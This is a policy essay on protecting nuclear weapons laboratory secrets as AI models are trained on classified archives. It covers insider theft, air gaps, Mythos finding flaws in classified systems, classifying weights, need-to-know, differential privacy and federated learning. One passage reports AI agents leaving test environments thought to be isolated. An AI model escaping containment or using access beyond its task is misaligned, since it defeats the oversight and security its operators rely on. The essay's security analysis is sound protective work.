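Energy Secretary Bill Richardson temporarily stopped classified computing at all three weapons laboratories in April 1999. The scandal also helped persuade Congress to create NNSA. By the end of 1999, Los Alamos was giving its scientists lie-detector tests, though Lee's case casts doubt on their reliability. A contractor reported that he had passed one in December 1998, but FBI experts then judged the same results inconclusive at best. The FBI gave him its own test in February and concluded that he was being deceptive.

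Portable storage remained a problem. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information disappeared from a Los Alamos vault and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. In 2006, police on a drug raid found classified laboratory files that a contract worker had taken home, some of them on a memory stick. The laboratories have increasingly removed drives and ports from most classified computers, which is more dependable than a lie detector because it works regardless of a person's motive. But somebody still has to move files in and out, and AI projects need to move unusually large ones.

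AI training also makes a thief harder to notice. Lee's colleagues were ready to testify that there was no legitimate reason to assemble such complete sets of files, but a team preparing training data now has one. The laboratories can no longer treat bulk copying as suspicious in itself, so they need to know which collections each project is approved to build and where every copy goes. Requiring a second person to approve each large transfer would also help.

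### Secrets released by mistake

Data can also leave by accident. In the mid-1990s, the government began declassifying historical records in bulk, and some contained nuclear secrets that reviewers outside the Department of Energy had failed to recognise. Congress ordered tighter checks in 1998 and extended them the next year to records already open to the public. According to the National Security Archive, the department had surveyed more than 200 million pages by early 2006 and withdrawn about 6,600.

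That is about one page in 30,000. Most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, which includes information such as where the United States once stored its weapons, and only a minority contained Restricted Data. The rate is therefore reassuring for weapon designs, but it is a poor guide to a weapons laboratory's files because most of the surveyed pages came from agencies that seldom dealt with nuclear secrets. A laboratory's files would contain many more such secrets.

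Digitising records for AI makes such mistakes more serious. If a laboratory scanned 10 million supposedly unclassified pages and the error rate were the same, about 330 of them would contain secrets. Anyone with access to the digital collection could find those pages by searching, whereas a researcher would have to happen to open the right box to find them on paper. Every backup would also contain another copy. If the laboratory trained an unclassified model on the collection, the secrets might also pass into the model's weights.

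Software could catch many of these pages. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would leave reviewers with about 100,000 to read instead of 10 million. One person reading 500 pages a day could finish in 200 working days. The program would need information about what the secrets look like, so it would have to run inside an enclave. The safest approach is therefore to scan old weapons records on classified machines, treat everything as secret at first, and release only the pages that reviewers have cleared.

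### Documents that reveal more together

Reviewers normally judge one document at a time, but several harmless documents can together reveal a secret. In the earlier example of the rubber seals, an invoice might list a supplier's additive, a shipping record might show which factory received it, and a staff newsletter might mention what that factory makes. None of these gives away much alone, but combined they show which additive the weapon's seals contain. American classification rules therefore let officials classify a collection even if every item in it is unclassified.

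Reviewers can't check every combination by hand. A collection of *n* documents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 documents contain about 5 billion. A reviewer working nonstop at one second per pair would need almost 160 years, and would still miss cases like the seal example, which requires combining three documents. A language model could look for risky combinations much faster, but someone would have to give it a list of the secret conclusions, and that list would be among the most sensitive documents in the laboratory.

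The same problem exists among documents that are already classified. Reno and Freeh say the test data on Lee's 1997 tape would have made his earlier tapes much more useful. Before he made the tapes, the complete set existed only on the secure computers of the design divisions at Los Alamos and one other laboratory. A training collection that covers codes, designs and tests would be another such set. It would be sensible to protect the whole collection more strictly than any single file in it, and to build smaller collections on separate subjects for projects that need only one of them.

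### What an air gap stops

An air gap works well against intruders on the internet because they have no connection to follow. In July 2025 hackers got into a small number of NNSA's ordinary systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, but there is no sign that they obtained classified data. An air gap also makes it hard to get stolen data out, because malicious software that finds a design file inside the enclave cannot send it over the internet.

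The air gap does not stop someone from copying data onto a memory stick, as Lee's last tape showed with older technology. It also cannot keep out all harmful software, because staff have to bring files in. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, almost certainly entered an isolated plant on portable drives. Its makers only needed to get software in, which is easier than getting a large archive out.

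Classified networks also run a lot of ordinary software, and an air gap does not remove its flaws. Staff can leave a known flaw in place or bring in a patch, which may break something or, in the worst case, carry malicious code. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the agency's classified networks suffered an outage in November 2026, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked to the patching of PHP, a popular program for running websites. AI adds to the files that staff must bring in, including new models, libraries and drivers, so a laboratory should test each one on a separate machine before installing it beside the archive.

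### Anthropic's Mythos on classified systems

AI has become very good at finding such flaws. On 23 June 2026, an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the company had worked with intelligence agencies on the test. The official added that the model could not necessarily have exploited the flaws as quickly as it found them.

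Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June. Citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, he said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The NSA declined to comment. After *The Economist* repeated the remark, some social media users turned it into a claim that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, replied that it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Joshi thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

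The official's version is safer to rely on, although it comes from one anonymous person. Warner's is second-hand, and he was arguing for compulsory testing of new models at the time. Both could describe the same exercise, since a tester who starts with an account on a network may well "break into" several systems on it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that the test was not an intrusion from outside. None of these accounts names a weapons laboratory.

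The test matters to the laboratories anyway, because their classified networks presumably contain similar software. An air gap makes it hard for an attacker to get in, but flaws inside the network determine how far the attacker can go once inside. If a model can find those flaws in hours, an insider with a single account could become much more dangerous, and so could a single infected update. A laboratory can use the same model to find and fix the flaws first. It should do so soon, because attackers will have comparable models. More than 100 security experts have told the government that Mythos is good at this work but "not uniquely good".

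### Linking the sites through a classified cloud

NNSA is connecting more of its classified data while AI is making weaknesses easier to find. The Secret Restricted Data cloud that it opened with Amazon in June 2026 will link laboratories and factories hundreds or thousands of miles apart. NNSA wants designers and manufacturers to use the same tools and work together in real time. An engineer could, for example, correct a drawing once instead of sending a new copy to every site. The agency says the cloud will maintain boundaries between users, but does not describe those boundaries.

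A shared system can also improve security. One skilled team can patch every site's software and watch all the logs. Staff have less reason to carry drives around, and having fewer portable copies would be a gain given the history at Los Alamos.

The drawback is that one successful intrusion may expose much more. NNSA has eight main sites. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in any year and holds an eighth of the data. If the sites are separate, the agency should expect to lose an average of 1% of its data a year. If they are linked with no internal barriers, a breach anywhere exposes everything, and the chance of at least one breach is:

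1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

Linking the sites makes the expected loss almost eight times larger. But if better central security cut each site's risk to 0.1%, the chance of a breach at any of them would fall to about 0.8%, and linking would have a slightly lower expected loss. Internal barriers would reduce the loss further. These probabilities are invented, and real breaches would not be independent, because a flaw in the shared software would affect every site at once. The expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case is, since a complete set of designs, codes and tests is worth more to a thief than the same files taken from different sites over many years.

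CSIS raises a similar concern about the laboratories' partnerships with AI companies and the proposed American Science Cloud, through which government, universities and industry would share scientific data. It warns that a breach at one partner could spread to others, and that attackers will look for the partner with the weakest security. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. The analysis does not cover the far more restricted Amazon cloud, so its warning applies only partly. It is most relevant to the unclassified systems around an enclave, where staff may prepare data or test training software before moving it inside.

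CSIS also warns that hackers who only want an AI company's commercial secrets might enter a system connected with nuclear work, and that the government could mistake this for preparation for an attack on its weapons, however little they steal. Keeping commercial development away from nuclear systems would reduce that risk, as would following the think tank's advice to verify everyone who joins the science cloud and leave the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

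NNSA's case for its cloud is therefore reasonable if the internal boundaries are strong. The agency could test them by giving a team of human and AI hackers an ordinary engineer's account at one site and seeing what they can reach at the other seven.

Those boundaries also have to hold against the laboratories' own software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that AI agents have already left test environments their operators thought were isolated, including one left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. An agent working with weapons records could use a forgotten connection or an overly broad permission within seconds, without intending to steal anything. Staff should check regularly that the air gap exists, and give each agent access only to the files its current task requires.

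## Keeping a trained model and its outputs inside

Once a laboratory trains a model on its archive, it has to guard the model's weights as well as the documents. The weights may hold many of the secrets in those documents, and anyone who copies them can question the model for as long as they like. The Department of Energy's published rules are broad enough to make such weights classified, but they give little guidance on a model's classification level or who may use it. The cautious approach is to give a model the highest classification of anything it learned from. This makes theft less likely, but it also makes the model considerably less useful and does little to enforce need-to-know.

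### What the weights contain

Weights are much easier to move than a paper archive, though they can take up more storage than the text they came from. Sandia's first 150 million tokens would take up about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest version of Chandler, the laboratories' joint model, has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 200 times as much as the text. Rounding each weight to half a byte would reduce this to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Any of these files would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

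A thief might still prefer the model, because it can answer questions. Laboratories also have to copy weights more often than documents, because every machine that runs the model needs a copy. But a transfer of 140 gigabytes is easier to notice than the 806 megabytes on Wen Ho Lee's tapes.

The amount of original wording that survives in the weights varies widely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and measured how likely each model was to reproduce the next 50 tokens of a passage exactly. The seven largest models had memorised some books very extensively, and smaller models had memorised less of them. The researchers could extract little from other books beyond the copyright notice. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised some of the same passages, and the study suggests that a few models had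 learned them from excerpts elsewhere, without training on the whole book.

Models seem much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in training, which should help the laboratories because some of their documents are rare. A famous novel is quoted all over the internet, whereas a 1962 materials report may exist in one version that appears twice in the training data. But weapons archives also contain carbon copies, successive drafts and specifications that engineers pasted into one document after another. A model is more likely to memorise these, and staff can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before training. The book results suggest that German goes too far in warning that the right prompts could extract "any confidential file" used in training. Since nobody can tell in advance which files a model will memorise, a laboratory still has to plan as if any of them could be extracted.

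A test that looks only for copied passages would also miss nuclear secrets that a model rephrases or infers. The Department of Energy's classification rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", separately from the medium that holds it. If the seal report from the earlier example names a secret additive, a model that cannot reproduce any sentence of the report can still reveal the secret by naming the additive. A model may also state a fact that no single document contained, as Treutlein and colleagues found with rules that GPT-3.5 inferred from examples.

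### How to classify a set of numbers

The same rule probably already makes such weights classified. It covers "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information", and a model that can output Restricted Data reveals it. The rule dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and its review procedures were written for material that a trained person can read.

Reviewers cannot read a model's 70 billion weights as they would a document. They also cannot cut out the secret parts and release the rest, because the weights are not divided into marked paragraphs, as documents usually are. Reviewers are allowed to decide only on subjects they have expertise in, and a model trained on the whole archive covers more subjects than any of them knows. If no guidance applies, the question goes to the department's Director of Classification, who has up to 90 days to decide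 whether new information is Restricted Data. In the meantime, staff must protect the item as at least Secret.

Staff have to protect an unreviewed item at the highest classification level it might contain. They can treat it as a working paper, but it needs a proper review if they keep it for more than 180 days or release it outside the group that produced it. A laboratory could treat an experimental model this way and destroy the weights within 180 days, but a permanent assistant would need the review.

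Officials can classify a collection of documents even if each one is harmless on its own, so they might also classify a model trained on all of a laboratory's open reports on one subject.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires staff to follow the markings on any data they use to train a model, and to control access to the model according to the data's sensitivity. These rules probably don't apply to models inside the weapons enclaves, because the guidance excludes AI that is a component of a national security system, a category that includes computers handling classified information.

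The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification of ordinary national security secrets, sent agencies a notice about AI in March 2026. ISOO (2026) forbids staff to enter classified information into AI systems connected to unapproved networks. It refers agencies to the existing rules for almost everything else and gives no guidance on how to classify a model trained on classified information. DefenseScoop (2024) had already reported that a Pentagon task force was writing classification guidelines for the military's use of language models.

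The clearest official answer comes from ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to the intelligence agencies from the office that oversees them. It requires each agency's chief AI officer to judge whether a model could reasonably "reveal or recreate" the classified data it has been exposed to. If so, its outputs take the highest classification and the strictest handling restrictions that apply to any of that data, unless classification guidance supports a different marking. Otherwise, staff classify its outputs as they would a person's work. The model must run on computers approved for anything it might reveal.

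The directive applies to intelligence agencies and not to NNSA's weapons programme, but the laboratories could sensibly borrow its test. The word "reasonably" is the test's weakness, because someone has to decide how much testing is enough to conclude that a model won't reveal a secret, and a model that hasn't revealed it in a thousand answers may do so in the next. One disclosure of Restricted Data could matter for decades, so the only safe assumption is that a model trained on a secret can reveal it.

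NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published with the FBI and several allied governments, advises that outputs should generally have the same classification as the input data. That rule works well when any classified information comes from the question or the documents supplied with it. It could mislead people using a model trained on classified data, because an engineer might type an unclassified question and get a Top Secret answer from the weights.

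### The price of the cautious rule

Under the cautious rule, a single document can raise the classification of a whole model. If a laboratory trains a model on 100,000 Confidential documents and one Top Secret report, the model becomes Top Secret, and staff with an L clearance can no longer use it, even though they could read every other document in the collection. It therefore helps to sort the training data by level first and leave out a few highly sensitive files unless the model needs them.

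The rule also makes it hard to use what the model has learned for unclassified work. If an engineer asks a Top Secret model for a short program that draws graphs, the program is initially treated as Top Secret. It may contain nothing secret, but someone has to check before the engineer can send it to a university. Suppose 1,000 engineers each ask 20 questions a day and want to use 5% of the answers outside the enclave. At ten minutes per answer, reviewing those 1,000 answers would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. Weapons laboratories would rather have people with the knowledge to do these reviews work on something else.

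Answers from trained weights are harder to review than answers from retrieved documents. A reviewer of nuclear information must rely on an official classification guide or a source document with marked paragraphs. Retrieval software can attach the passages it used, so the reviewer can check their markings. A model answering from its weights provides no reliable record of the answer's sources.

AI might speed up the reviews. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 2026 order to try out ACME, a set of Air Force tools, within six months. If the pilot goes well, the system will become the single reference for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which designated officials have always made. An Air Force notice in August put the Pentagon's paper backlog at about 140 million pages. At that volume, an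 error rate of 0.1% would mean 140,000 misjudged pages.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and under-classification, and that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that AI could misclassify things faster than people do, and that an adversary could work out a secret from several individually harmless releases. His point that most mistakes matter little is weaker for a model trained on weapon designs, because a much larger share of its answers would be sensitive. ACME also couldn't release Restricted Data on its own authority, because only Department of Energy reviewers can declassify it. At the laboratories, such a tool would be most useful for identifying answers that clearly don't need an expert, such as the graph-drawing program.

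### Need-to-know inside a model

Everyone who uses a trained model gets the same weights, so there is no control over which users can draw on a particular file in its training data, as there is when a librarian hands out files. German quotes Brian Raymond's example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read reports from spies in China. If the agency had trained its assistant on everything, the analyst could ask it for the real names of the agency's agents in Asia.

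Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, calls this a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." With too little data, the assistant can't do its job.

Strict need-to-know would let people use a model only if they were entitled to read everything in its training data. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 cleared staff and 200 of them may see any given collection. If access to one collection had no connection with access to another, the number allowed to see all of three collections would be:

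1,000 × 0.2³ = 8

Real access overlaps far more than that, because people who work on one part of a weapon often need to know about the neighbouring parts. But the number of people allowed to see every collection can only fall as the laboratory adds more. A model trained on the whole archive would have very few lawful users, and they would be the senior designers who least need help finding things. NNSA proposed its knowledge assistant mainly for newcomers, who would not be allowed to use such a model.

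Training the model to refuse questions that go beyond a user's access is a poor substitute, because the secret stays in the weights and one failed refusal can expose it. The model would also have to recognise every question that bears on a secret, including innocent-looking ones about rubber additives.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The military faces the same problem on a larger scale. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train special versions of their models on classified data. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercial data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The new models might learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

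Training would take place in data centres approved for classified work, which would hold both the data and a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only rarely and with the right clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well the models did after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. This test is a good step because it could show that training isn't worth the trouble before anyone takes the risk.

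The reported terms cover the data but not who owns the trained weights. Those weights would combine the company's most valuable product with the government's secrets. The company couldn't take them back to its offices, and the government presumably couldn't give them to a rival company to improve. Both sides would need to agree in advance who may copy the model, who may inspect it when it fails, and who destroys it when the contract ends.

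Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He said that if different parts of the department shared one model, people could learn things they weren't cleared to know. He wasn't especially worried about secrets reaching the public, because the models would be separate military versions. He is probably right to rank the risks this way for ordinary use, although a stolen copy of the model would do more damage than an internal leak.

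No one has publicly confirmed that such training has begun. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to use their AI on classified networks. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* quotes the stated purpose, to "augment warfighter decision-making". Inference could serve that purpose without training on classified data.

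### Smaller models and searchable stores

One way to restore need-to-know is to train a separate model for each compartment. Only people who may read the seal reports get the seal model. This is simple to enforce, because the laboratory controls access to the whole model as it would to a vault. But it defeats much of the purpose of training, because the seal model can't connect a seal report with a paper in the adhesives collection.

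The laboratory couldn't train a model for every combination of collections either, since ten collections can be combined in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways. It takes less computing to leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each collection. The software would load only the adapters for collections the user may read. Adapters trained separately don't always work well together, and the laboratory would still have to guard each one as classified.

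The other approach is retrieval, which keeps the secrets out of the weights and in a store that checks each user's access. In Raymond's example, the analyst's store would contain no documents about China, so no question could extract any. The index needs the same protection as the documents because it is built from their contents, and the software that checks permissions has to work correctly every time. Still, staff can correct a wrong permission in a minute, which isn't possible with weights.

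A store also makes it much easier to change suppliers. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. An office that keeps its secrets in a store can connect a new model to the same files. If the Pentagon had trained Claude on its secrets, it would have had to repeat the training on another company's model and dispose of the old weights.

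Stores leave two problems unsolved. Carlson's reason for training Chandler was that the laboratories can't easily share their documents, and a store doesn't help people who aren't allowed to search it. Two passages that a user is allowed to read can also reveal a more sensitive fact when combined, and the classification rule lets reviewers assign the combination a higher level. A model that summarizes several documents at once will make such combinations more often than an engineer reading them on paper.

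The most practical arrangement is probably to combine training with lookup. A laboratory could train a model on material that everyone in a large programme may already read, such as general manuals and the documentation for its codes, and keep designs, test records and anything with a Sigma label in the store. The model would learn the laboratory's vocabulary and methods, but it would have to look up anything in the store each time, under the name of a person with permission to see it.

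### Differential privacy protects single documents

There is also a mathematical way to limit what a model can reveal about its training data. Differential privacy requires that the result of training be almost the same whether or not the data includes any one document. Let *D* be the full collection, *D′* the same collection with one document removed, and *M* a training process that involves some randomness. *S* is any set of possible results, for example all the models that would name the secret additive. The process is differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*:

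Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The condition also has to hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The second number, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails.

If ε = 1 and δ = 0, and a model trained without the seal report would have a 1% chance of naming the additive, perhaps by luck, then adding the report to the training data can raise that chance to at most *e* × 1%, or about 2.7%. The usual method is to cap how much any single document can change the weights, then add random noise to the changes. NSA notes that the operator must set a privacy budget beforehand and that stronger protection makes the model less accurate at its task. The calculations also take more computing power.

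This protects a single document, but nuclear secrets usually appear in more than one. A test result may appear in the original report, later summaries, the settings of a simulation and a dozen presentations. If a fact is in *k* documents, removing each one can change the probability by up to another factor of *e*^ε, so with δ = 0, removing them all can change it by a factor of up to *e*^(*k*ε). The table continues the example with ε = 1.

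| Documents that contain the fact | Largest possible factor | Limit on the chance that the model reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | none |
| 1,000 | *e*¹⁰⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁴³⁴ | none |

When a fact appears in five or more documents, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees any protection. A model wouldn't necessarily reveal a fact even if it appeared in 1,000 documents. Bringing the factor for 1,000 documents back down to 2.7 would require ε = 0.001, and with that much noise the model would probably learn almost nothing from the archive.

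Differential privacy is designed to protect individual records while letting a model learn general patterns. This works when the patterns are harmless, as when a hospital learns that smoking causes cancer without revealing whether any particular patient smoked. In a weapons archive, however, the general patterns, such as how a material behaves or why designers prefer one shape, are often the most valuable secrets, and they are also what the laboratory wants the model to learn.

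Even the allowance δ needs more care than usual. A process that published each document in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 100,000 documents and δ = 1/100,000, it would publish one of them on average. A company might accept a somewhat smaller δ for customer records, but a weapons laboratory would want a very much smaller one.

Differential privacy could still help protect facts that occur only once, such as an employee's medical exemption or an odd remark in one inspector's notes. But it can't justify moving a trained model to a lower classification.

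### What the exchanged weights reveal

In Chandler, federated learning keeps each laboratory's documents on its own machines, so nobody has to combine them in one collection, and a thief who breaks into one site doesn't get the other two sites' files. But the laboratories exchange model weights, which carry information about the documents used to train them.

A laboratory's copy after a round of training can be more revealing than the finished model. All three sites start the round with the same weights, so subtracting those from one site's new weights shows the change that its documents alone produced. Carlson considered having a central server average the copies every time, or having a randomly chosen site do it each time, which is called swarm learning. The team uses the central server for larger models because swarm learning needs too much memory at the sites. Either way, the machine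 that does the averaging receives each laboratory's separate copy.

Cryptography can hide the separate copies, so that the server learns only their average. NSA recommends a technique of this kind, secure multi-party computation, for training. With only three participants it has an obvious limit. In the earlier example of a single weight, the three sites ended a round at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, and the plain average was 0.50. If the first two sites compare notes, they can work out the third:

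3 × 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.50 = 0.80

They can do the same for every other weight. The laboratories belong to one agency and all hold clearances, so two of them are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who got into two of them could do the same calculation.

The finished model can also leak information in a more ordinary way. Every laboratory receives a copy trained on all three archives, so engineers at Los Alamos could ask it about things that only Sandia's documents contain. The project is meant to share that knowledge, but need-to-know is supposed to control who receives it, and keeping each laboratory's documents at its own site doesn't do that.

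According to Sandia Lab News, further research aims to produce a model that "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it." This is a reasonable goal for preventing copied text, but it is close to a contradiction as protection for secrets, because a model that understands a classified report can explain the report's findings. The article gives no measurement of how much Chandler has memorised. The team could measure this without risking a real secret by planting invented facts in the training documents, some once and some hundreds of times, then checking which ones engineers at the other laboratories can get the model to state.

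### Destroying a model

Sometimes the only remedy is to destroy the weights. A blog post from Canisius University describes a hypothetical model approved for Secret information that gives an answer containing something Top Secret. The model would then be Top Secret, and its operators would have to take it offline and start cleaning the machine. This could happen even if no one had loaded a wrong file, because the model could combine two Secret facts into a more sensitive one. The post suggests having a second model, on a Top Secret system, check the first one's answers, but says this would be technically difficult to build.

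The Department of Energy's AI policy says staff should handle spills of classified information with the existing procedures. These work well for a document, which staff can delete, but staff can't reliably remove one report from a model's weights. They have to go back to the original model and train it again without the report.

Retraining is manageable for models of the size the laboratories have been training. In Carlson's trial, the 8-billion-weight model took 45 hours to train on 2 billion tokens using four chips. At the same speed, Sandia's 150 million tokens would take under three and a half hours. A federated run would take longer, but a laboratory could still retrain whenever it found a serious mistake, provided it had kept the base model and an exact list of the training documents. A company that had trained a frontier model from scratch on the same secrets might have to discard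 months of work.

Finding every copy is harder. In each round of federated training, three sites produce new weights and the server produces an average, so eight rounds create 32 sets of weights. Staff may keep many of these, because Carlson wants the software to save its progress so that a failed run can restart, and backups add more copies. NSA advises overwriting old drives or destroying the encryption keys that make them readable. Destroying the keys also works on a forgotten backup, as long as the laboratory encrypted it and controls the only key.

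Engineers will also have pasted the model's answers into reports, and someone may have used those answers to train another model. The intelligence agencies' directive requires a central register of models and asks agencies to trace data from a model's inputs to its outputs as far as they can. A weapons laboratory would need both in place before its first training run, because nobody could reconstruct these records from the weights afterwards.
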